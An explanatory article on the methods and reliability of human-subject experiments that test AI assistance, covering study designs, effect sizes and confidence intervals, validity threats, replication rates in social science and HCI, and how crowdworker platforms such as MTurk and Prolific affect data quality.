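# Sampling, crowdworkers and reproducibility in human-subject studies of AI assistance

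## What do studies of AI assistance measure, and what makes a result reliable?

An AI assistance study is an experiment that compares how people perform or make decisions with and without an AI system. The people may be doctors planning a treatment, programmers fixing code, or members of the public deciding whether a headache calls for an ambulance. The AI system is usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies. Developers and regulators use the results to judge how a system affects its users, which tests of the system alone cannot show. People in AI policy often call these experiments "human uplift studies". *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) calls that name a misnomer, since access to AI does not always improve performance.

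Many participants are crowdworkers, whom researchers pay per task through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific. A platform's members form a participant pool, the set of people a study can recruit from. Other researchers recruit professionals through email, partner organizations and social media. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such experiments, and the 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

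### Three common designs

In a randomized comparison, researchers assign each participant by chance to work with the AI system or to a control group that works without it. If participants chose for themselves, those who chose AI might be more skilled or more motivated, and the comparison would mix those differences with the effect of the tool.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK through Prolific and gave each up to two short medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a course of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each used a different LLM from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. When the researchers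 gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The researchers detected no difference between the groups on the course of action.

In a within-participant design, each person works both with and without the AI system, so researchers can compare people with themselves. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had 101 US physicians write management plans for six cases each: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat interface to the model GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. In dermatology, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) also used this design, with 736 paired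 decisions by 46 physicians.

Testing each physician both with and without the AI takes fewer participants than comparing separate groups, because differences in skill between physicians largely drop out. *Bloom* (2025), a study of an LLM tool for behavior change, estimated that detecting a moderate effect would take at least 34 participants for a comparison within persons and at least 128 for a comparison between groups. The drawback is carryover. A physician who has just seen the AI list follow-up tests may remember to list them on the next case without it. Wu and colleagues varied the order of the conditions across physicians and adjusted for case order, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

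In a preference evaluation, people see two AI answers to the same question and choose the better one. For *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), seven medical professionals compared health answers from ordinary LLMs with answers from versions that first looked up reference material. Such a comparison has no control group of people working without AI. It can support the claim that these judges preferred one system's answers to another's, but it cannot, by itself, show that a patient who read the preferred answer would make a better decision.

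Claims that people become faster or more accurate with AI need one of the two designs with a no-AI condition, and a measurement of whichever improvement is claimed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomized study in which five people tried to reproduce the computational results of 20 papers, with and without an AI agent. They finished sooner with the agent, which supports a claim about speed for those five people. The researchers had no answer key for the reproductions, so they could not check whether the agent also made the work more accurate.

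### An invented study of sixty crowdworkers

A small invented study can illustrate the statistics. Researchers recruit 60 crowdworkers and randomly assign them to two groups of 30. Everyone answers the same ten questions, one group with a chatbot and the control group without. The chatbot group gets 6.5 questions right on average, and the control group gets 5.5. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, is 2 questions in both groups.

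An effect size states how big a difference is. The plainest version here is one extra correct answer out of ten. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, which gives Cohen's d:

d = (6.5 − 5.5) / 2 = 0.5

*Bloom* follows the convention that a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average person in the chatbot group does better than about 69% of the control group. How much that improvement matters depends on the questions. For example, one more right answer in ten matters far more in prescribing drugs than in a pub quiz.

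The difference of one question is an estimate, and another sixty people would have produced a somewhat different one. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary between studies by chance. For these groups it is 2 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 0.52 questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, so here it runs from roughly −0.03 to 2.03 questions.

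That interval is a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. At one end the chatbot makes people very slightly worse, and at the other it adds two correct answers in ten. The "95%" describes the method. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference, provided the calculation's assumptions held. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true difference, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that a high proportion of people in empirical studies overstate this certainty.

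Because the interval includes zero, researchers would conventionally call the result "not statistically significant". The matching P value is about 0.06, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This P value is the probability of seeing a gap of at least one question, in either direction, if the chatbot made no difference and every other assumption held. It does not show that the chatbot has no effect. Greenland and colleagues stress that the best-supported value is the estimate itself, here one question, and that zero is only one of many values compatible with the data. A true gain of two questions fits these data exactly as well as no gain, since both are one question away from the estimate.

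Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the chatbot improves scores by half a standard deviation, the invented study of sixty people has about a 48% chance of producing a significant result at the usual cut-off.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the original data, code and methods of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results from studies that address the same question with new data. The result here is reproducible if a colleague repeats the calculation on the sixty scores and gets a difference of one question, and it has replicated if the colleague recruits new crowdworkers and again finds a gain of about that size.

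Some sources say "reproduction" when they mean a study on new participants. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) acknowledges that the organization's own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data. It also distinguishes robustness, which means testing the same question on the same data with a different but defensible analysis. In the invented study, that might mean leaving out anyone who finished all ten questions in under a minute. Success on one of these checks does not guarantee success on another.

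A replication also doesn't have to fall on the same side of the significance cut-off as the original study. Suppose a second team runs the invented study with 240 people and again finds a difference of exactly one question. Its interval would run from about 0.49 to 1.51, which excludes zero. The second paper would report a significant effect and the first would not, even though their estimates are identical.

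### Four ways a result can mislead

A study's validity is how well it supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts a standard scheme with four kinds of validity, each of which can fail while the others hold.

Construct validity fails when a measure doesn't capture what the study is meant to measure. In the invented study, a participant could paste each question into the chatbot and copy out the reply. The extra correct answer would mostly reflect what the chatbot knows, and would not support a claim that it improves people's reasoning. Even flawless randomization would give only "a credible answer to the wrong question", as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts it.

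Trust ratings are a common example. They are easy to collect, but good decisions depend on whether people follow an AI system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies that measured this behavior, and they argue that trust ratings do not reveal it. Someone who trusts a system highly may also accept its errors. If the invented chatbot group reported more trust at the end of the session, that would not show that they had become better at spotting wrong answers.

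Internal validity fails when something other than the AI caused the difference. If the chatbot group also received a short lesson on how to break a question into parts, the gain of one question might come from the lesson. Contamination, where some of the control group open a chatbot in another browser tab, hides part of a real effect. If six of the 30 people in the control group did so and gained as much as the chatbot group, the measured difference of 1 would correspond to a true difference of 1.25. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get hold of the drug.

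Dropout can similarly distort a result. If the five weakest members of the invented control group averaged 2.5 correct answers and quit before the end, the control average would rise from 5.5 to 6.1 and most of the chatbot's apparent advantage would disappear. Bean and colleagues checked for this problem and found no sign that dropout depended on the group. Of the 101 people who left after the preliminary survey, between 20 and 30 came from each of the four groups.

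Participants' expectations are harder to control for. A drug trial can give the control group a dummy pill, but people generally know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and they may try harder because they expect it to help. The five participants in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* were also coauthors of the paper, which acknowledges that this could have influenced their behavior. That seems a serious weakness in a study of speed, since effort directly affects speed.

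Some physicians in the study by Wu and colleagues did not use the AI when it was offered. When the researchers regrouped the cases by actual use, the advantage of AI looked larger. This larger figure is weaker evidence about cause than the original comparison, because only the offer of AI was randomized. Physicians chose whether to use it, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

Statistical conclusion validity concerns chance and how researchers handle it. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average over many studies, but not in every study, so the invented chatbot group may have had a few more knowledgeable people than the other group by chance. If the chatbot had no effect, a gap of one question or more would still appear in about 6 of every 100 such studies. The risk grows when researchers measure many outcomes. If the invented team had recorded twelve unrelated outcomes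 and the chatbot affected none of them, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about 46%, and a paper that reported only that result would look convincing.

A study lacks external validity when its participants or tasks are unlike those the claim is about. Testing a chatbot with sixty crowdworkers answering ten short questions gives little evidence about whether it would help nurses on a night shift. Cost is often the reason for the mismatch. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied legal work with law students because practicing lawyers' time was too expensive. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Studies of professionals can have the same problem. Wu and colleagues caution that their results, which come from outpatient questions to specialists, may not carry over to patients in hospital.

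The AI system is part of the setting too. The invented result comes from one version of one chatbot, and the maker may replace that version before the paper appears. Researchers can rerun an automated test on the new version fairly easily, but to repeat the invented study they would have to recruit another sixty people, because the original sixty have already seen the questions.

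## How often do results hold up when studies are repeated?

Nobody seems to have measured a replication rate for AI assistance studies as a group. Large projects have measured one for the social and behavioral sciences, and for short online experiments with crowdworkers, which use many of the same methods. Researchers have repeated only a few individual experiments on people and AI, partly because most researchers in that field do not share the data or software others would need.

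### The social and behavioral sciences

The widest evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), drew on a random selection of papers published between 2009 and 2018 in well-known journals in fields such as psychology, economics and business. The team took one or more positive claims from each paper, usually statistically significant ones, and tested them again with new participants or with existing data that the original researchers had not used. They completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers.

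A replication counted as a success if it found a significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 151 of the 274 claims replicated, or 55.1%. Some papers supplied several claims, so the team also calculated a rate that gave each paper equal weight, counting two successes out of four claims as half a success. That rate was 49.3%. About 40% of papers showed no significant effect when repeated, and about 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

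Small samples in the replications are unlikely to explain the failures. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but most effects turned out to be smaller. The team measured effects with Pearson's r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. The median r fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one variable that goes along with the other, so for a typical effect that share fell from about 6% to about 1%.

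Effects would shrink somewhat in replications even if every original researcher had done careful work. A study that overestimates an effect by luck is more likely to reach significance, and so more likely to be published and chosen for replication. The replication's result is not selected in this way, so its estimate is lower on average. Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, but this added little selection because 89.6% of all claims in a subsample of 200 papers were already significant.

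Statistical significance is only one way to judge whether a replication succeeded. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion, with a median of 49.3%.

The same replication can succeed by one criterion and fail by another. In the invented chatbot study, the version with 240 people found a gain of one question (interval 0.49 to 1.51). Suppose a new team repeats it with 1,000 people and finds a gain of 0.4 questions (interval about 0.15 to 0.65). The replication succeeds by the usual standard, because the gain is significant and in the same direction. It fails if the new interval must contain the original estimate, because one question is well above 0.65. That test was the strictest of the thirteen criteria, and it produced the figure of 28.6%.

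If the new team had recruited only 240 people and found a gain of 0.2 questions, with an interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, the replication would have failed the significance test. But pooling the two studies would give a combined gain of 0.6 questions, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.96, which excludes zero. Pooling was the most lenient criterion because it counts the original result, which the team picked for being positive, as part of the evidence. It produced the figure of 74.8%.

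Which criterion to use depends on the decision. A significant effect in the same direction is a reasonable test of whether a tool helps at all, provided the replication is large. A hospital weighing the tool's benefit against its price needs to know the size of the effect, so it should pay more attention to how much the effect shrank in the replication.

A replication can fail even when the original claim is true, because it may miss a real effect by chance or differ from the original study in a detail that turned out to matter. It can also succeed when the claim is false, because a flaw in the design, such as letting participants copy out the chatbot's replies, would bias every repeat in the same way.

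There is some reason to think the SCORE figures carry over to AI assistance studies. Replicating such a study requires new participants, so the relevant figures are those for SCORE papers tested with newly collected data. Of these, 47.8% replicated, with the median r falling from 0.28 to 0.11. Success rates also differed little between disciplines, ranging from 42.5% to 63.1%, a spread that chance alone could easily produce. But the papers date from before LLM chatbots were in wide use. The team also started replications only where feasible, for 198 of 1,500 eligible papers, and those may not be typical of the rest.

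### Online experiments on Mechanical Turk

Experiments on MTurk are closer in method to AI assistance studies, many of which also give short tasks to crowdworkers. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) identified 41 social science experiments that used MTurk and were published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) between 2015 and 2018, and picked one significant finding from each.

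The team also wanted to test decision markets as a way of choosing which studies to repeat. In a decision market, people trade on an outcome, and the final prices determine what happens next. Here, 162 social scientists each received tokens worth $50 and traded on whether each finding would replicate, so a finding's price can be read as the traders' combined estimate of its chance of replicating. The traders knew in advance that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between. Without the random draw, nobody would have had a reason to trade on studies they expected to finish in the middle.

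The replications also ran on MTurk and used the same rules for excluding participants. They averaged 1,018 people, compared with 292 in the original studies. Ten of the top twelve studies replicated (83%), as did four of the bottom twelve (33%) and neither of the two randomly chosen studies. Overall, 14 of the 26 replicated (54%).

The average effect size fell from a Cohen's d of 0.563 to 0.253, which is 45% of the original. In the 12 failed replications, the new effects were close to zero, at around 3–5% of the original size. In the 14 successful ones, they were about 70% of the original size, so a finding can be real and still be exaggerated. If the one-question gain in the invented study were exaggerated to the same degree, the chatbot's true benefit would be about 0.7 questions.

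The 54% figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a typical experiment of this kind replicates, because nearly all the repeated studies were ones that traders in the market were most confident would either succeed or fail. Of the 17 studies in between, 15 remain untested. The replication rate for the full set of 41 could therefore be anywhere from 34%, if all 15 failed, to 71%, if all 15 succeeded.

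The market's forecasts suggest that the true rate is nearer the middle of that range. The average forecast was 57.6% for all 41 studies and 58.5% for the 26 that the team repeated, so the selection did not obviously favor strong or weak findings. The forecasts were also close to the actual results for both the top twelve studies (86.6% forecast, 83% actual) and the bottom twelve (29.6% forecast, 33% actual). About half is a fair guess for the whole set, but it relies on the traders' forecasts for studies that nobody has repeated. Even if the 26 studies had been a random sample, 14 successes would give a 95% interval from 33% to 73%.

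Holzmeister and colleagues point out that these rates are similar to those from earlier projects that repeated laboratory experiments. The results therefore don't suggest that MTurk experiments of that period were unusually unreliable, though they aren't evidence about the platform's current members.

The gap between the top and bottom groups also suggests that experienced readers can partly tell which findings will hold up. A simple survey of the same forecasters did almost as well as the market. SCORE found something similar on a larger scale. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that human predictions collected by two methods were correct for about 76% and 78% of replication outcomes. None of the three automated systems that SCORE tested predicted outcomes consistently well.

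### Human-computer interaction

Many experiments on people and AI appear at conferences on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. The largest is CHI. In *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction*, Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2026) identified every CHI paper that had shared both its study data and its analysis code, and used these to try to reproduce the published results. They succeeded fully for 49% of the papers.

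This 49% measures reproducibility, which is a much easier test than the one behind the similar SCORE figure. The researchers had the original data and code, but in about half the cases they could not recover everything in the paper. A failure does not mean that the finding is wrong, because the cause may be a missing file or an outdated software package. The team worked only from public repositories and did not ask authors for help, according to a review of the paper on CHI 2026 map, a website that summarizes conference papers. With help, the rate would probably have been higher.

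For comparison, SCORE precisely reproduced 77% of the papers that had shared both data and code, and got approximately the same result for 91%. The two projects may have defined success differently, so the gap is only a rough sign that HCI results are reproduced less often.

Outsiders cannot run this check on papers that share neither data nor code. The results in those papers may be correct, but it would be surprising if they had fewer errors, since authors who post their data and code have a reason to check them before strangers do. SCORE offers a limited comparison. When its teams had to rebuild a dataset from public sources such as a census, they precisely reproduced only 11% of the results, though part of that drop reflects the difficulty of rebuilding a dataset rather than errors in the original paper. Data from an experiment on sixty crowdworkers cannot be rebuilt this way because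 no public source contains them.

Most HCI papers have fallen into this group. *Are You Open?* (Ballou, Warriar and Deterding, 2021) cites one study that found data sharing below 3% at CHI in 2016 and 2017, and another of CHI PLAY, a sister conference on games, that found that fewer than 5% of papers came with open data and none shared analysis code. *Revibing Code from Papers* (Adar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 2–3.5% of CHI authors release their code. At these rates, and with half of the attempts failing, outsiders could confirm the published numbers of only one or two papers in a hundred. In SCORE, by contrast, data were available for 24% of 600 papers.

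*Transparency of CHI Research Artifacts*, a survey of people who published at CHI in 2018 and 2019, found that some did not share their research materials because they misunderstood the purpose of sharing or did not know of reliable places to host files. Only 34% of those invited replied, and they may have been the ones who cared most about the subject. The 18 early-career researchers interviewed for *Embracing Transparency* (2024) described barriers including a lack of time, training and incentives, along with worries about privacy and intellectual property. Privacy is a serious obstacle to sharing interview recordings, but usually a small one for a table of scores from an online experiment.

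### Repeated experiments on people and algorithms

Direct replications are rare across the field. Ballou and colleagues cite a count in which 3% of HCI articles in four outlets in 2014 were replications, many of them accidental. Among experiments on people and AI, the best-tested finding is about algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than people.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when they could change them only slightly. They also forecast more accurately as a result.

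Two teams have since repeated this. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a different task. The team preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited 300 people through Prolific and excluded 20 who failed attention checks. Participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, from details such as the temperature and the time of day, and earned a bonus for accuracy. One group had to either use a statistical model's predictions unchanged or do without them. A second group could shift each prediction by up to 50 bikes. A third always saw the predictions and could change them freely.

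The main finding held up. Of those who could make limited adjustments, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. With about 90 people in each group, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly 9 to 37 percentage points, so we can be fairly confident that allowing adjustments increased use of the model, but not by how much. Accuracy also improved, with an average error of 128 bikes in the group that couldn't adjust, 110 with limited adjustments and 100 with complete freedom. But the model's own average error was about 80, so people who could change its predictions freely probably made them worse overall.

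Bohlen and colleagues also tested their own hypothesis that people would use the model more if they could see how it worked. Half of the participants saw charts of how each factor affected the prediction. Among participants who then had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the charts used it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not. The interval for this difference runs from about −11 to 18 percentage points, which is consistent with both a useful benefit and some harm. The team calculated that it would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one it observed.

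The earlier replication gave less clear results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the adjustment experiment on MTurk and Prolific. They describe the original finding as partly confirmed and report difficulties in reproducing it. They also tested "process control", their term for giving people a say in how the model is built. A workshop version of the work, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, reports that letting people choose the training algorithm made them more willing to rely on the model, but letting them choose its inputs did not. Combining process control with adjustable forecasts brought no further gain, though these newer results also need to be replicated.

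For other questions, the evidence comes from separate studies that agree. Designers often hope, for example, that people will use AI advice more wisely if the system explains it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared AI advice with and without explanations in a randomized experiment and found no evidence that explanations improved reliance, in line with four earlier studies that it cites. Explanations that contained examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice. Agreement among several teams using different tasks is some evidence, and in one respect it is better than an exact repeat, because a flaw in one task is less likely to affect all the results. But repeated null results from modest samples can also mean that every study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

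Researchers can also repeat a study by giving the same task to different people. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public and people at the US Military Academy at West Point identified airplanes with AI advice. The public rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time and the West Point group 44.4%. Both groups made this mistake significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The paper calls the rejection of correct advice "algorithm aversion", whereas Dietvorst and colleagues used the term for choosing not to rely on an algorithm at all. Studies can appear to confirm or contradict one another because they use the same term for different things.

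The algorithm-aversion replications used forecasting models that return a single number, and a team can rebuild such a model years later. Direct replications of experiments with LLM chatbots, including those on creative work, seem to be even rarer. Most published claims that chatbots help people are based on experiments that nobody has independently repeated. Repeated ratings of AI answers don't count as direct replications, and neither do meta-analyses, which pool different studies without rerunning them.

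### Collins's criticism and the replies to it

Jason Collins, who writes about behavioral science and has worked on using AI to improve financial decisions, read hundreds of papers on experiments with people and AI. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) concluded that the field operates "as if the replication crisis never happened". Collins criticized the research for weak theory, small samples, almost no preregistration, and so many possible choices of analysis that one was likely to give a positive result. Fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data. When Collins emailed authors to ask for data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, and most never answered.

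Collins was looking for ideas to apply in finance and did not draw a random sample or publish a count, so the figures are one reader's impression. But people who have measured the same things found similar results. The sharing rates at CHI, for example, are consistent with the figure of "fewer than 10%". Collins also quotes the rules of three major conferences, which all encourage authors to share materials but do not require it.

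Collins's claim that there was no trend in the right direction also looks too pessimistic. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of CHI papers that included their interview protocols rose from 2% in 2017 to 25% in 2022. An interview protocol is easier to share than data, and it doesn't let anyone check a result, but habits are changing. The replication by Bohlen and colleagues, which appeared two months after Collins's essay, came with a preregistration and a public repository.

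Collins advises adjusting one's beliefs only slightly after a new result until independent, preregistered replications agree with it. That seems right for a single small experiment with a barely significant result. SCORE and the PNAS replications suggest that, even in established fields, about half of such findings fail to reach significance again and the effects average less than half their original size. The advice would be too strict if applied to every study. In the PNAS project, replications succeeded for nearly all the findings that forecasters trusted most, and a large preregistered experiment with open data deserves more confidence than a small one with neither preregistration nor open data.

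One reply to such criticism is that replication is the wrong goal for HCI. Iarygina and colleagues note that its value "remains contested" in the field and argue for the more modest goal of reproducibility. Part of the reason is that HCI researchers often study a new prototype with particular users in a particular place. *Context is Key for Reproducibility of Empirical Studies in Human-Computer Interaction* (Vanderdonckt and Vatavu, 2025) argues that general frameworks for reproducibility can miss this context of users, devices and surroundings.

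Differences in context are a fair defense of a paper that fails to replicate if its main contribution is a new design, but a weaker one if it claims that an AI system helps people. If the benefit appears only with certain users in a certain setting, researchers should state that limit, which they can find by repeating the study with other users and in other settings. A researcher who claims that a tool improves decisions in general, and then attributes a failed replication to differences in context, has given up the general claim.

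Collins also raises the more practical objection of cost. He does not expect a replication crisis in this field, because too many experiments rely on custom software that nobody will pay to rebuild. Instead, he expects companies to test the ideas and drop those that don't work. That may happen for ideas that affect sales or clicks, but a company can easily miss that its users are making slightly worse decisions.

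The cost of repeating a study varies a great deal. Bohlen and colleagues paid 300 people about £13 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, or roughly £1,300 before platform fees. Many teams could afford to repeat a study like that. An experiment with an elaborate interface used to need months of programming, but AI coding agents have changed this.

Adar and colleagues tested how well coding agents could rebuild research software from the published paper alone. They chose ten systems without public code from UIST, a conference on interface technology. They gave each paper to two or three agents and scored the results against a list of features, with full marks for a feature that worked and half marks for one that partly worked. After at most two rounds of feedback, the best version of each system scored 94% on average, and the lowest of these scores was 80%. For most systems the first attempt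 cost under $15, and most automatic runs took less than half an hour. The tests used models from spring 2026, and coding agents have improved since.

That removes much of the force of the cost objection, but a rebuilt interface is not yet a replication. Adar and colleagues ran no user experiments on the new versions. An AI model wrote the feature lists from the papers, so a copy was not penalized for lacking a feature that the original authors forgot to describe. One author remembered an important feature that the paper had left out. The agents also departed from the papers, in one case ignoring the printed instructions to the language model and writing their own. This hardly matters when testing whether an interface can be built, but different instructions could change the advice that participants receive and thus the result of an experiment.

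Studies are harder to repeat when the AI model they used has been retired. One of the systems had relied on GPT-3.5, and the rebuilt version used newer models from Anthropic. The newer models made fewer mistakes, so users had less need for the parts of the original interface that helped them deal with mistakes. If the original model is unavailable, a new team can ask whether a current model helps people with the same task, which is often the more useful question. But if the result differs from the original, the team cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or the change of model caused the difference.

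Software can also help with the rest of the procedure. The tool by Liu and colleagues turns a paper's description of a study into a program that researchers can run on "silicon participants", LLMs that play the part of people. Twelve social scientists each tried it on a study they knew. The tool flagged 98 places, about eight per study, where information seemed to be missing, unclear or contradictory. Some flags may have been the tool's own errors, but the number supports Collins's complaint that published descriptions often leave out what a replicator needs. Simulated participants can reveal a confusing question or a missing step, but Liu and colleagues do not accept them as evidence about people, so a replication still needs human participants.

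## Does it matter where the participants come from?

Random assignment makes a comparison fair among the people who take part, wherever researchers find them. It doesn't make those people careful or similar to the nurses or programmers that a claim may be about. Both qualities depend on the participant pool. The pool is also now a practical problem for anyone repeating older work, because Amazon permanently closed MTurk on September 30, 2026.

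### How people get into a sample

On MTurk, a researcher posted a task with a title, a description, the pay and a stated duration. Workers browsed the available tasks, previewed some and accepted the ones they wanted. When a worker finished, the researcher either approved the work and paid for it, or rejected it and paid nothing. MTurk gave every worker an approval score, the share of their completed tasks that clients had approved.

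*Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) reports that more than 500,000 people had at one time signed up for Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Kauffman joined in 2015, needing to work from home after a serious illness, and came to rely on it as a full-time job. Many others were single parents, caregivers or people with disabilities. *Crowdsourcing Samples in Cognitive Science* (Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reviewed comparisons between US MTurk workers and the wider population. The workers tended to be younger and more educated, but had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed or underemployed. They were also more introverted and scored higher than other common samples on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard. People who enjoy thinking hard might rely on a chatbot less than the average person does.

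Researchers typically narrowed the pool further by accepting only workers in one country with a high approval score. Stewart and colleagues report that both filters had large effects on data quality. But MTurk set the approval score at 100% until a worker had completed 100 tasks, so a filter for 95% approval let in every newcomer unless the researcher also required a minimum number of completed tasks.

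Among the workers who qualified, places usually went to whoever arrived first. The sample therefore varied with the time of day, and small studies filled up before most workers had seen them. Stewart and colleagues found that small samples over-represented the "savviest workers", who used software and online communities to find tasks quickly. The invented chatbot study, with sixty people, would have been especially likely to over-represent them too. To get a broader mix, the team could have released the places in batches over several days.

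Prolific admits participants differently. It tells them that people hear of it mainly by word of mouth and through social media. Many then join a waitlist. Prolific invites people based on the demographic groups and expertise researchers currently need, so some wait hours and others months. It doesn't accept people from every country, and the excluded countries include some outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An outside company verifies each person's identity, and Prolific says it runs more than 110 checks on response quality.

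These steps give researchers a more balanced participant pool, but they don't guarantee a balanced sample in any one study. Prolific's *Data you can defend* advertises that datasets are complete in under two hours on average. A study that opens and closes within one weekday morning will miss many people who can't look at their phones at work.

Panel marketplaces add another layer between the researcher and the participant. The researcher orders a sample, for example 500 adults with quotas for age and sex, and a supplier fills the order. *Truth To Be Told*, a market research trade article from Greenbook, describes suppliers that recruit through affiliate networks and mobile platforms. Most of them now buy respondents from several other providers to meet quotas, budgets and deadlines. The sample may match the population on age and sex even though the researcher doesn't know where the people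 came from or what the original recruiter promised them.

### Comparing data quality between platforms

Researchers usually judge data quality by whether participants pass attention checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) found that participants from Prolific and CloudResearch, a rival recruitment service, did better on these measures than those from MTurk, the survey company Qualtrics and a pool of undergraduates. The finding applies to the platforms as they were then, and MTurk no longer exists. The students' weaker results are still relevant because students were the usual participants before crowdworkers.

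The largest recent comparison is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preregistered study from 2026. It recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms, with about 400 in each of 13 conditions. Some platforms were direct panels, which recruit their own members, some were marketplaces, which combine other companies' respondents, and some were hybrids. The study scored human respondents on seven aspects of their behavior. Direct panels did better than hybrids on nearly every measure, and hybrids did better than marketplaces. These differences were several times larger than the effect of automated respondents or of people using AI to write their answers.

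Direct panels charged more per response but cost the least per response of acceptable quality. For example, suppose a direct panel charges $2.00 per response and 95% are acceptable, while a marketplace charges $1.50 and 60% are acceptable. An acceptable response then costs $2.11 from the panel and $2.50 from the marketplace.

Prolific's own staff ran this comparison, which Bradley, the company's chief executive, describes as the work of "our research team". Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific paid for the study and employs two of its authors, including the lead author. Prolific recruits its own participants, so the study favored its business model. Preregistration limits how far the team could have chosen its analysis to suit the company, and Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis who was not involved, called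 the work "rigorous". The study used only participants with high approval ratings, so researchers who skip that filter should expect worse data. The broad ranking seems believable, but an independent team should repeat the study before anyone relies on the exact differences.

Even good platforms supply some bad data. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), the psychologist Justin Sulik estimates that 5–10% of responses are likely to be junk, depending on the platform. Some of it comes from people who lie about where they live. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, showed pictures to MTurk workers who were supposedly in the US and had a record of providing poor data. When an object had different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal, 96% of them gave the Indian name. Litman's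 team also found people buying and selling MTurk accounts on Facebook, which makes country filters easy to evade.

Junk responses can bias an AI assistance study in either direction. Suppose three of the thirty people in each group of the invented study don't read the questions. If all six guess, they gain nothing from the chatbot, and the measured benefit falls from 1 question to 0.9. But the three in the chatbot group might paste every question into the chatbot and get 8 right, while the three in the control group guess and get 2.5. The measured benefit would rise to 1.45 questions, even though the chatbot helped the attentive participants no more than before.

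None of these comparisons tested whether an experiment gives the same result on different platforms. Qarout, Checco and colleagues (2019) came closer in *Platform-Related Factors in Repeatability and Reproducibility of Crowdsourcing Tasks*. They repeated the same crowdsourcing tasks, of the kind used to label data for AI systems, on different platforms and at different times. Under certain conditions, data quality differed significantly between platforms but stayed stable over time within a platform. The stability over time is compatible with the finding that the mix of workers changes through the day, because a different mix can label data equally well.

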